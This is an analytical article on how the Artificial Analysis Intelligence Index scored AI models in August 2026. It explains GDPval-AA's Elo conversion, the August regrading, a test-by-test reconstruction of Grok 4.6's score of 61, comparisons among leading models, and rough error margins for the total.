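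The risk varies among public tests. A model only has to memorize the letter of each correct answer to exploit a leak of GPQA Diamond. GDPval-AA tasks, such as writing a report or making slides, have no single right answer to memorize, but a developer could still train a model on the 220 public tasks with a judge similar to those used in the index. A gain on AA-Omniscience or CritPt is therefore better evidence of ability than an equal gain on a public test.

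### How GDPval-AA turns files into a score

GDPval-AA has the largest weight and the most complicated scoring. Its tasks come from GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. According to *GDPval-AA v2*, an encyclopedia article on systems-analysis.ru, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on the kind of work they do. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220, five for each of 44 occupations.

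In one example, the model acts as the sound technician for a touring band and must produce a one-page PDF showing where the five musicians stand and where the microphones, amplifiers and loudspeakers go. The page also needs numbered lists of inputs and outputs that match the drawing. The instructions contain details that are easy to miss, such as a drummer who sings but does not use an earpiece.

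#### Submission

Each model attempts each task once in Stirrup. It works on an isolated computer that already holds the task's reference files. It can run commands, search the web, open web pages and, if it accepts images, view them. When the conversation exceeds 70% of the text the model can take in at once, Stirrup has the model summarise its progress and then clears the older turns.

The model receives a warning as it nears the limit of 250 turns. To finish, it must name the files to submit. It can also give up with a short explanation, but it can't ask questions. This is one difference from a real job, where a client would usually see a draft and ask for changes.

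#### Comparison

The software takes two models' submissions for the same task and labels them A and B at random. It sends both, with the task and its reference files, to one judge from a panel of three. The judge receives documents as both text and images so it can consider their layout, then picks the submission that better responds to the task.

Comparing every pair of models on all 220 tasks would be wasteful, so Artificial Analysis currently spreads the comparisons evenly at first and then concentrates on models with similar ratings. The winner of a lopsided match is easy to predict, so the result adds little information. The firm changed its sampling in September, so the procedure in August may have been somewhat different.

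#### Rating

The next step is to find the ratings that best explain all the verdicts. The Elo formula gives a probability for each verdict under any proposed set of ratings. A program searches for the set under which the actual verdicts would have been most likely, and counts a tie as half a win for each side. With only two models, the result is easy to calculate. If one won 60 of 100 comparisons, its rating would be

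400 × log₁₀(60/40) ≈ 70 points

above the other's. With many models, the program has to fit all the gaps at once. A model's rating then depends on whom it beat as well as how often.

The work of human experts, fixed at 1000, sets the level of the scale.

#### Conversion

An Elo rating can't go directly into an average of percentages. Artificial Analysis converted it with the rule

GDPval-AA score = (Elo − 500) / 2000,

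and counted anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The firm's methodology page now gives this formula for AA-Briefcase, a test it added in September, but GDPval-AA used it too. In August, Artificial Analysis labelled the chart of real-world work tasks on its home page "(Elo-500)/2000". In July, systems-analysis.ru had given the same formula, with the same limits, for GDPval-AA v2.

Under this rule, human experts' work would score 0.25, which is worth 5 points on the index. Grok 4.5's July rating of 1543 converts to 0.52 and contributes 10.4 points. A lead of 100 Elo points is worth one index point. That is a large lead, since it means the judges prefer the model's work 64% of the time. The divisor of 2000, like the 20% weight, is a choice. Dividing by 1000 instead would double the effect of every gap, as long as no model reached the upper limit.

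Claude Fable 5's rating fell from 1818 points in June to about 1756 in July, according to systems-analysis.ru, a drop equivalent to 0.6 index points. Artificial Analysis froze each model's rating when it added the model, to keep such drift out of the index. The evidence that this freeze applied in version 4.1 is indirect but consistent. The encyclopedia article describes it, VentureBeat reported the same practice for version 4.0, and the current methodology page still lists the test as "frozen & scaled".

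Freezing a model's rating keeps its score from changing when the model itself has not. The drawback is that models released months apart keep ratings from comparisons with different groups of competitors. Freezing also means the ratings on the public leaderboard may differ from those in the index.

#### Doubts about the judges

On the day version 4.1 launched, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, criticised GDPval-AA for relying on AI judges and an unclear human rating. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) summarised his criticism as a reason to put less trust in the index's rankings.

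OpenAI built an experimental automatic grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts about 66% of the time, while human experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time. This is some evidence of how well a model can judge this kind of work, but OpenAI's grader was a different system from the panel in the index.

Random mistakes by the judges make models look more alike, but they do not favour any model. Suppose one model's work is truly better on 80% of tasks, a gap of 241 Elo points. If the judges pick the wrong submission a fifth of the time, the better model will win only 68% of comparisons, and the gap will shrink to 131 points. The ranking stays the same as long as there are enough comparisons.

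Judges' consistent preferences are a bigger problem, because more comparisons do not remove them. For example, judges may give too much weight to good formatting. In OpenAI's original study, which used human judges, Claude Opus 4.1 came first and did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was best at accuracy and following instructions. Rewarding formatting is partly legitimate, since clients also want slides that look good. But a well-formatted spreadsheet with a wrong total should lose, and a judge has to check the numbers to notice the error.

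Model judges may also favour work by models from their own family, so Artificial Analysis hides the models' names and uses a panel of judges. In September it changed the panel to Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it called "current model versions", so the August judges were probably older models from the same three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If they did favour their own families, Grok would have lost points to its closest competitors, the Claude and GPT models. Artificial Analysis later checked for this bias on a legal test, using a panel that included Grok 4.7, and found "minimal bias". That is reassuring, although the test involved different judges and a different kind of work.

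Mollick's other complaint, about the human rating, is harder to dismiss. Under the Elo formula, Claude Fable 5's June rating of 1818 meant that the judges would be expected to prefer its work to a human expert's 99% of the time. In OpenAI's study nine months earlier, human judges rated the best model's work as good as or better than the experts' on just under half of the tasks. Models had improved a great deal in the meantime, but AI judges may also like AI work more than people do. Artificial Analysis did not explain in its June announcement how it measured the human rating.

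This matters a lot for claims that a model outperforms professionals, but much less for the ranking. If the judges undervalued the experts' work by 100 points, every model's index score would be about one point too high and the gaps between models would not change.

### The regrading of 6 August

The August patch affected four tests, which together made up 44% of the index. Artificial Analysis adopted a new version of 𝜏³-Banking from Sierra, which corrected errors in how it scored agents that ran into problems and then recovered. Previously, for example, an agent that used the wrong tool and then fully corrected the mistake could have received the wrong grade.

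Artificial Analysis changed the model judges on Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, replaced the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview across the three tests. A weak judge may reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the reference answer, such as 1/√2 instead of √2/2. The firm chose Luna for its "strong agreement with human judgment" and attributed the slight rise in scores to more reliable grading.

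The change also means that one OpenAI model, Luna, grades 30% of the index, on which OpenAI's own models compete. Luna compares each answer with a reference, which gives it less freedom than the judges on GDPval-AA, who decide which of two reports is better, so favouritism is less likely to have much effect. But any weakness in Luna, such as accepting vague answers too readily, would now affect three tests. Only Terminal-Bench, SciCode, GPQA Diamond and CritPt, with a combined weight of 36%, use no model judge.

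#### Less than a point, or two points?

Artificial Analysis said that most models moved by less than a point. Yet the rounded scores of three prominent models rose by two:

| Model | Artificial Analysis, 17 July | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 61 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54 | 56 |

Rounding does not fully explain the difference. A score that rounds to 54 is below 54.5, and one that rounds to 56 is at least 55.5. Grok 4.5 therefore gained more than one point, as did the other two.

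The firm's statement can still be correct. Most of the models it tracks are far below the top, and it reported that the largest rise was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The leading models may have gained more than most. There is good reason to expect this, because a judge that wrongly rejects correct answers takes the most points from models that give many of them. If it rejects one correct answer in 20, a model that gets 60% right loses three percentage points, but a model that gets 10% right loses only half a point. Similarly, a fault in the scoring of agents that recover from trouble would lower the scores only of models that can recover.

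Adding two points to the index required fairly large changes in scores, either an average rise of about 4.5 percentage points across the four tests or a rise of about 14 on 𝜏³-Banking alone. Either is possible when a grader has been making mistakes, but Artificial Analysis did not announce how much these models' scores had changed on each test.

Another change between mid-July and 6 August might have contributed, but the public record contains no likely one. Artificial Analysis's version history lists nothing between 4.1 and 4.1.1. The update feed on its home page, which in August went back to 24 July, includes one other change of method, a 30 July revision to the calculation of cost per task that does not affect the scores.

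It could also have refreshed the frozen GDPval-AA ratings, as it did once under version 4.0. But the ratings of both Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 had fallen since the models joined the index, so a refresh would have moved their scores in the wrong direction, lowering Fable 5's by about 0.6 index points and Grok 4.5's by about 0.2.

The patch is therefore the most likely source of the whole increase, although how much came from the new graders and how much from 𝜏³-Banking is unknown. The gaps between the three models stayed the same after rounding, so the regrading had little effect on their relative positions. Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 61 on the August grading, so comparing Grok 4.6's score with Sol's July score of 59, from the earlier version, would wrongly suggest a two-point lead.

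## 12 August 2026: how Grok 4.6 reached 61

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 six days after the regrading, so Artificial Analysis scored it with the new graders from the start. It scored 61, five points above Grok 4.5's regraded 56. SpaceXAI described the training in general terms and gave few numbers. Artificial Analysis published a result for each test, so readers can recalculate the 61 almost exactly and see which tests the five-point gain came from.

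### Training

SpaceXAI made Grok 4.6 by further training a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) of Grok 4.5. *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure required by European Union law, lists Grok 4.6 as a "fine-tuning of Grok 4.5". SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places both models in the same "1.5T-scale" family. The data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, ends in January 2026 for both. Grok 4.5 was three times as large as its predecessor, which may explain part of its 16-point gain, but size can't explain Grok 4.6's further gain of five points.

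Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.5 differ in their training after pretraining. Both went through a supplemental run, in which a model keeps learning from a smaller, more carefully chosen body of data. SpaceXAI made this run longer for Grok 4.6. It used text that other models had written about reasoning and advanced technical subjects, along with "high-quality engineering data", some of it from as late as June 2026. It also improved the optimizer, the procedure for adjusting the parameters after each batch of data. Both models' supplemental runs included anonymized records of how people work in Cursor.

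SpaceXAI then used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example solutions. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) explains that engineers mainly use this technique to make a model's answers user-friendly. The technique does more for an agent, because each example can be a complete record of a task, including the reasoning, commands, results and finished product. SpaceXAI had Grok 4.5 produce a new set of these records, covering science, software engineering and office work. The company varied the effort setting and the harness, then used model-based checks to remove "problematic" records.

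SpaceXAI did not say why it replaced the old examples, but an obvious reason is that Grok 4.5 was a much better agent than Grok 4.3, which SpaceXAI names as a source of its model-generated data. Copying Grok 4.5 alone would produce a model about as good as Grok 4.5, so the filter matters. If Grok 4.5 completes a task in three of ten attempts and the checks remove the seven failures, the new model learns only from successes. The variety of harnesses may also have helped on the Intelligence Index, because its three agentic tests each use a different harness.

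The last stage was reinforcement learning on agentic tasks, including office work and general coding, with special environments for web development, computer-aided design and kernel optimization (speeding up the small programs that run on AI chips). SpaceXAI reported that on long tasks the model had begun to test its own work more often before moving on. This should help on Terminal-Bench, where a model that fails a single check fails the whole task.

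#### What SpaceXAI left out

SpaceXAI did not say how much longer the supplemental run was, how many tokens it covered or how much computing power it used. It also gave no count of the reinforcement learning tasks, although it had said "hundreds of thousands" for Grok 4.5. The European disclosure gives the size of the training text only as "more than 10 trillions tokens", the highest of three bands on the form. That figure covers Grok 4.5 and the update together.

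The documents also leave the starting point unclear. The run "longer than Grok 4.5's" could have begun from the finished Grok 4.5, in which case Grok 4.6 received all of Grok 4.5's training plus more. It could also have begun from a checkpoint that SpaceXAI saved before fine-tuning Grok 4.5, in which case the company redid the later stages with better material.

SpaceXAI published no comparison with a version of the model that skipped one of the stages, so outsiders can't tell how many of the five points came from each stage. It also didn't say whether it had kept the index's public test tasks, such as the 220 from GDPval, out of the training data. This is the most important omission for interpreting the score, because SpaceXAI trained the model on office work, which GDPval-AA measures.

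### Rebuilding the score

Artificial Analysis reported the three agentic results on the day of release. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*, the model's own page on the firm's website, lists the others. Each result times its weight gives the points that the test contributes:

| Measure | Grok 4.6's result | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.4% | 16% | 14.14 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Elo 1753, converted to 62.65% | 20% | 12.53 |
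| 𝜏³-Banking | 50.7% | 14% | 7.10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.5% | 6% | 5.61 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 44.1% | 12% | 5.29 |
| AA-LCR | 81.0% | 6% | 4.86 |
| SciCode | 53.0% | 8% | 4.24 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 46.23% | 8% | 3.70 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination rate | 60.26% | 4% | 2.41 |
| CritPt | 19.7% | 6% | 1.18 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **61.06** |

The conversion for GDPval-AA is (1753 − 500) / 2000 = 0.6265.

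The percentages mean that Grok 4.6 correctly answered about 185 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and about 950 of the 2,158 in Humanity's Last Exam. It solved roughly 153 of SciCode's 288 programming steps. It succeeded in 69 of 350 attempts at CritPt's physics problems and handled 246 of 485 conversations correctly in the banking test.

The three agentic tests carry half of the weight and supply 33.8 of the 61 points, or 55%. GDPval-AA has a larger weight than Terminal-Bench, but Terminal-Bench contributes the most points because Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on it, close to the maximum. The other leading models also got about 14 points from Terminal-Bench, so it did not set Grok 4.6 apart.

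Grok 4.6 missed 39 points, 21 of them on GDPval-AA, 𝜏³-Banking and Humanity's Last Exam. No model can earn some of those points in the near future. Full marks on GDPval-AA would require a rating of 2500, at which the judges would prefer a model's work to Grok 4.6's about 99% of the time. A score of 61 therefore does not mean that a model can do 61% of a fixed set of work.

#### How far to trust the sum

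This is a reconstruction, not the firm's own calculation, and it uses the seven results from the model's page as they stood in December. Artificial Analysis says that by then it had corrected the answer keys of AA-LCR, given SciCode programs more time to run and moved to a version of AA-Omniscience with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. These three tests make up 26% of the August index. If their results were two percentage points too high or too low on average, the reconstructed total would be off by about half a point.

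The effort setting may differ as well. Most results on the page are at xhigh, the highest setting for Grok 4.6, but SpaceXAI labels both the 61 and the 1753 as results at high. The model card reports four other tests at both settings. Going from high to xhigh added about one percentage point on three of them and seven points on the fourth, a test of circuit design. If the extra reasoning raised each of the seven later results by one point, the total at high effort would be 60.6, which still rounds to 61.

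The Elo conversion is also an assumption, though a well-supported one, and the total can be used to check it. The results other than GDPval-AA add up to 48.5 points. For the total to round to 61, GDPval-AA has to contribute between 12 and 13 points, and the conversion rule gives 12.5. The match to within a tenth of a point is partly luck, because the published score is rounded and errors in different inputs can cancel out.

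The banking result is the weakest input. Artificial Analysis reported 50.7% in August, but by December the model's page showed 43.3%. With the lower figure, the total would be 60.0. The page gives no reason for the change. More reasoning effort would not normally make a model so much worse, and luck alone would seldom move a result based on 485 conversations by seven points. The firm may have rerun the test after it was changed. The Terminal-Bench result hardly changed. Its December figure of 88.0% amounts to one fewer success in 267 attempts.

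### Five points, not seven

The headline score rose from 54 in July to 61 in August, and two of those seven points came from the regrading.

Grok 4.5's results suggest how most of those two points arose. In July it scored 33% on 𝜏³-Banking, but Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5* now lists 42.1%. If the August correction to the banking test caused that rise, it added 1.3 index points, and the new graders on the three question-answering tests would have added the rest. The correction probably did cause it, since it concerned agents that make a mistake and then recover. But the 42.1% could also come from a later run, like the 43.3% for Grok 4.6.

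The remaining five points come from comparing the two models on the same tests with the same graders. SpaceXAI labels both scores as high effort, so the gain did not come from using Grok 4.6's new xhigh setting. (Grok 4.5 had no setting above high.) However, high effort may not mean the same amount of reasoning in both models. Grok 4.6 cost more per task than Grok 4.5 at the same input and output token prices, which suggests that it used more tokens.

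Applying the August weights to both models splits the gain as follows:

| Measure | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Change in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1526 | 1753 | +2.3 |
| 𝜏³-Banking | 42.1% | 50.7% | +1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.6% | 88.4% | +1.1 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination rate | 46% | 60.3% | +0.6 |
| CritPt | 15.4% | 19.7% | +0.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42.7% | 44.1% | +0.2 |
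| AA-LCR | 79.3% | 81.0% | +0.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.1% | 93.5% | 0.0 |
| SciCode | 55.0% | 53.0% | −0.2 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 52% | 46.2% | −0.5 |
| **Reconstructed index** | **56.0** | **61.1** | **+5.1** |

The sum for Grok 4.5 also matches its published score, so the match for Grok 4.6 is less likely to be a coincidence. About nine tenths of the gain came from the three agentic tests.

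#### Office work

GDPval-AA accounts for almost half of the five-point gain. If Artificial Analysis kept Grok 4.5's July rating of 1543 in the index, as it appears to have done, the gain from GDPval-AA was 2.1 points instead of 2.3, and the total gain was 4.9.

Artificial Analysis later compared the two models again, with newer judges and a different method of fitting the ratings. Grok 4.6 scored 1661 and Grok 4.5 scored 1388. The new scale is not comparable with the old one, and Grok 4.6 now had the benefit of xhigh effort, but the gap remained large, so the August result did not depend on one panel of judges.

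#### The terminal and the bank

Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on Terminal-Bench, succeeding in 18 more attempts than Grok 4.5, which scored 81.6%. Artificial Analysis ran both models with the Terminus 2 harness. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives 83.3% for Grok 4.5, but that run used Grok Build, so comparing it with Grok 4.6's score would understate the improvement by almost two percentage points.

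The 1.2 points from banking are much less certain. On the two models' pages, which may reflect the same later version of the test, Grok 4.6 leads by only 43.3% to 42.1%, a difference worth less than 0.2 index points. If that is the better comparison, the real improvement over Grok 4.5 was about four points. However, if Grok 4.5's other results in the table are right, it scored at most 46% on banking in August, because a higher score would have raised its total above 56.5 and Artificial Analysis would have published 57. Grok 4.6 was therefore probably ahead by at least five percentage points, or 0.7 index points, on the August version of the test.

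#### Fewer answers from memory

AA-Omniscience shows the largest changes outside the agentic tests, and they nearly cancel out. Accuracy fell by about six percentage points, while the non-hallucination rate rose by 14. The comparison is rough because the figures for Grok 4.5 come from July, with the full set of questions and the old grader. A harder selection of questions could explain part of the lower accuracy, since a few weeks of further training seem unlikely to erase so much knowledge.

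Of every 100 questions, Grok 4.6 answered about 46 correctly and 21 incorrectly, and it declined nearly all the rest. Grok 4.5 answered 52 correctly and 26 incorrectly. Like its predecessors, Grok 4.6 was right about two times in three when it gave an answer. It seems to have become more likely to decline, but no better at detecting which of its answers are wrong. Under the August weights, giving fewer right and fewer wrong answers raised its Index score by about a tenth of a point.

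### Agentic work and static reasoning

Artificial Analysis wrote that Grok 4.6's strongest results were "on agentic work rather than static reasoning", where static reasoning means answering questions without tools. Grok 4.6 got 50.7% of the banking conversations right, one of the two best results of any model. Its highest score, 93.5%, was on GPQA Diamond, a test of static reasoning, but that test had become easy for leading models. Comparing Grok 4.6 with other models, or with its predecessor, on the same test is therefore a better guide to its strengths than comparing its percentages on different tests.

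The comparison with other models supports the remark. Only Claude Opus 5 was clearly ahead of Grok 4.6 on GDPval-AA, and Grok 4.6 was level with the leaders on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 61 overall, although it was behind Grok 4.6 on GDPval-AA and 𝜏³-Banking. Unless it had a clear lead on Terminal-Bench, it must have made up most of the difference on tests without tools. This inference is slightly uncertain because models with the same rounded score can be almost a point apart.

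From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, the weighted average of the three agentic tests rose from 58.4 to 67.5, while that of the other tests rose from 53.6 to 54.6. The second increase may overstate the improvement, since the later Grok 4.6 results used xhigh effort. If the December banking result replaces the August one, the agentic average still rises by about seven points.

GPQA Diamond left little room for improvement, since a perfect score would have added only 0.4 points to the index. Three other static tests left much more. Grok 4.5 had missed more than half of Humanity's Last Exam, nearly half of SciCode and 85% of CritPt. Grok 4.6 gained 1.4 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam and lost two on SciCode. Of the three, only CritPt improved noticeably, with 15 more successes in 350 attempts.

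This is roughly what one would expect from the training. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on agentic tasks teach a model how to carry out work but add little to the facts it learned in pretraining. Surprisingly, the supplemental data on reasoning and advanced technical concepts seems to have done little to raise scores on the science tests, though CritPt may show some effect. The data may also have helped the model reason during agentic tasks, but we can't tell from these totals.

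The pattern is also consistent with SpaceXAI having trained on the tasks in all three agentic tests, which are public, or on close imitations of them. AA-Omniscience and CritPt, the two tests with mostly private material, contributed only about 0.4 of the five points.

Agentic tests with private tasks can separate the two explanations, and Artificial Analysis runs several outside the August index. In AutomationBench-AA, a model carries out business processes across simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. On the 657 unreleased tasks that the firm uses, Grok 4.6 scored 67.0%, up from 57.9% for Grok 4.5. In AA-AnalystAgent, a model answers questions about spreadsheets by writing and running code, and it gets credit only if it is right in all five attempts. Grok 4.6 did this on 33 of the 80 private questions and Grok 4.5 on 28, both at high effort. On GDP.pdf, where models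 answer questions about long documents without tools, Grok 4.6 scored 17.2%, down from 18.8% for Grok 4.5. Training on the public test tasks may have contributed to the index score of 61, but it can't account for the gains on tasks that SpaceXAI had not seen.

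## How far apart the leading models were

Five of the leading models scored within about three points of each other in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 63, Claude Fable 5 scored 62, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 both scored 61. Artificial Analysis placed Grok 4.6 "just ahead of" Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 without giving Kimi K3's score, but that model's results on the individual tests add up to about 60. Artificial Analysis rounds its published totals, so when two models are listed one point apart, the actual difference can be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points.

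### Effort settings

Grok 4.6 ran at high effort and the other four models at max. More effort can raise a model's score considerably. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, scored 58 at low effort and 66 at max, where it used 11 times as many output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But effort labels aren't equivalent across companies. GPT-5.6 Sol used 12 million output tokens on the index at medium effort, fewer than the 13.1 million Fable 5.1 used at low.

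Grok 4.6 also had the xhigh setting, but in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Luna*, which uses the August version of the index, Grok 4.6 still scores best at the high setting. The August comparison therefore used each model's best listed result, which is a sensible way to compare what the models can do.

In August, Grok 4.6 tied with Sol at Sol's max setting. Comparing the models at settings with the same label would have favoured Grok. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that, on a later version of the index, Opus 5 scored 51 at max and 48 at high, while Sol scored 47 at max and 42 at high. Grok 4.6 scored 44 at high on nearly the same version. With every model at "high", Grok would have been two points ahead of Sol instead of three behind, and still four behind Opus 5.

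### The model behind the model

Fable 5's score of 62 is the joint result of two models. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 block some requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training one model on another's output). According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a tester can either count a blocked task as a failure or switch on a fallback that sends the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis switched on the fallback.

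In June, the fallback answered about 8% of the tasks in the index. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that most of these tasks were science questions from GPQA Diamond, AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam, and that the rate on Humanity's Last Exam was 9%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 2% on GDPval-AA when the model came out. These rates come from the version of the index in use before 16 June. Artificial Analysis did not publish a rate for the August score.

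The 8% has a smaller effect on the total than it suggests. AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam contain almost 90% of the questions in the August index but carry only 24% of the weight. If the count weights every question equally, it mostly reflects those two tests.

If Artificial Analysis had counted the refusals as failures, Fable 5 would probably have scored 61 or 60. This rough estimate assumes that the filters blocked 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and the accuracy half of AA-Omniscience, which together had 26% of the index's weight, and that Opus 4.8 answered half of the blocked questions correctly. Those answers would be worth 0.09 × 26 × 0.5, or about 1.2 index points.

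The filters lower Fable 5's score much less than that when the fallback is on. If Fable 5 would have scored ten percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on the blocked questions, it lost only about 0.2 points. Its score of 62 is therefore a good guide to the performance customers get with the fallback on, though those who leave it off get worse performance. The score slightly underestimates what Fable 5 could do without the filters.

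Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) notes that its July tests of Claude Opus 5 also ran with a fallback, Opus 4.8, although the August announcement attached "with fallback" only to Fable 5. The fallback probably had a smaller effect on Opus 5's results, because the filters on Opus 5 are narrower. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, explains that these filters reroute requests for cyberattacks but not questions about biology or chemistry.

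### Different routes to similar totals

Artificial Analysis published the results of each test as a chart, and not all of the numbers are available as text. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* has nearly a full set for that model, and the announcements of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 supply part of the picture for the two Claude models:

| Measure | Weight | Grok 4.6 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
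|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 20% | 1753 | – | 1723 | 1824 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 88.4% | 85.0% | – | 89% |
| 𝜏³-Banking | 14% | 50.7% | 46.0% | about 42% at most | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 44.1% | 46.9% | 55.5% | 53% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 46.2% | 46% | 65.4% | – |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination rate | 4% | 60.3% | 49% | 36.4% | 50% |
| SciCode | 8% | 53.0% | 59.5% | – | – |
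| GPQA Diamond | 6% | 93.5% | 93.5% | – | – |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 81.0% | 88.7% | – | – |
| CritPt | 6% | 19.7% | 23.4% | – | – |

The numbers come from different dates. The AA-Omniscience percentages for Opus 5 and Kimi K3 date from July and the old graders (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The two Claude ratings on GDPval-AA date from 1 September. The banking figure for Fable 5 is an inference from Fable 5.1, which scored nine points higher but does not seem to have beaten the record of 51.3% that Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* lists for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max.

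#### Kimi K3

The nine results other than GDPval-AA add up to 48.5 index points for Grok 4.6 and 48.4 for Kimi K3. Grok 4.6 led Kimi K3 by 1.2 points across the terminal and banking tests, and by almost half a point more because it gave fewer wrong answers. Kimi K3 made up nearly all of that difference on SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt.

Grok 4.6's lead therefore came from office work. Kimi K3's August rating on GDPval-AA is missing, but on the later version of the test Grok 4.6 scores 1661 and Kimi K3 scores 1543. A gap of 118 points changes the index by 1.2 points, which would put Kimi K3's total at 59.8.

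Kimi K3's 46.0% on Banking may come from the same later run in which Grok 4.6 scored only 43.3%. If so, using that run for both models would cut Grok 4.6's overall lead from 1.3 points to about 0.3.

#### Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 did much better than Grok 4.6 on tests of knowledge. Its lead on Humanity's Last Exam added 1.4 points to its index score relative to Grok 4.6's, and its higher accuracy on AA-Omniscience added another 1.5. Grok 4.6 made up about one point because it declined to answer more often, and at least 1.2 on the banking test. Their totals are only one point apart, but a user asking obscure factual questions would notice a large difference between the models.

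Part of that gap may be due to timing. Artificial Analysis appears to have kept Fable 5's June GDPval-AA rating of 1818 in the index. By September the rating had fallen to 1723. Using the September rating would lower Fable 5's total by 0.95 points, leaving it about level with Grok 4.6.

#### Claude Opus 5

Opus 5 had no such glaring weakness in the results available. It led on GDPval-AA, matched Grok 4.6 on Terminal-Bench and beat it by about nine points on Humanity's Last Exam. That last gap was probably a little larger by August. Opus 5 had been level with Fable 5 on the exam in July, and the new grader seems to have since raised Fable 5's score by about two points. Grok 4.6 was better only at holding back wrong answers and probably at banking, where Opus 5 was not among the top three.

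Opus 5 entered the index with a rating of 1861 on GDPval-AA, which tests office work. At that rating, the test accounts for 1.1 points of Opus 5's two-point lead over Grok 4.6.

#### GPT-5.6 Sol

Sol reached 61 with a quite different mix of results from Grok 4.6's. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) describes Sol as slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience, with a higher hallucination rate. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%, so Sol almost never declined to answer. With results like GPT-5.5's, Sol would get about one index point less than Grok 4.6 from that test. Sol also trailed Grok 4.6 on banking and, by a quarter of a point, on GDPval-AA.

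Sol must have made up the difference elsewhere, including in physics, where it scored higher than both Claude models on CritPt in July.

#### What the ratings mean for a reader of reports

Grok 4.6 has an expected win rate of 54% against Sol on GDPval-AA, or 118 wins and 102 losses over the 220 tasks. The rate is also 54% against Fable 5, using Fable 5's September rating. Opus 5 would beat Grok 4.6 about 60% of the time, and Grok 4.6 would beat Kimi K3 about 66% of the time on the later version of the test.

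Someone who gave the same assignment to Grok 4.6 and Sol every day for a month would have trouble telling which was better. They would notice the difference between Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 sooner.

### Statistical error

Artificial Analysis gives confidence intervals for its GDPval-AA ratings, and the intervals for Grok 4.6, Fable 5 and Qwen3.8 Max overlap. Its August announcement gives no interval for the total Index score. Some testers publish an interval for every result. In Vals AI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, most of the margins are between 0.3 and 5 percentage points.

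An approximate margin for the total can be worked out from the number of tasks. Evan Miller of Anthropic set out the standard method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller treats the tasks in a benchmark as a sample from all the similar tasks that its designers might have written. With a different sample the model would have scored a little higher or lower, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a test with *n* tasks that a model either passes or fails, and a pass rate of *p*,

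standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

On Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.6 passed 88.4% of 89 tasks. The formula gives 3.4 percentage points, and multiplying by the test's weight of 16% gives 0.54 index points. The same steps for the other tests give:

| Measure | Tasks | Standard error of the result | In index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 𝜏³-Banking | 97 | 5.1 percentage points | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 3.4 | 0.54 |
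| CritPt | 70 | 4.8 | 0.29 |
| SciCode | 288 steps | 2.9 | 0.24 |
| AA-LCR | 100 | 3.9 | 0.24 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 220 | about 23 Elo points | 0.23 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 1.8 | 0.11 |
| AA-Omniscience, both measures | 6,000 | under 1 | 0.06 |
| **Whole index** | | | **1.0** |

Independent errors partly cancel out, so the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. Banking and Terminal-Bench, which together have 186 tasks and 30% of the weight, account for about three quarters of that sum of squares. Adding another hundred banking tasks would improve the precision of the index more than adding thousands of knowledge questions, which would hardly change it.

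A result usually lies within two standard errors of its true value, so Grok 4.6's 61 means roughly 59 to 63.

#### Assumptions

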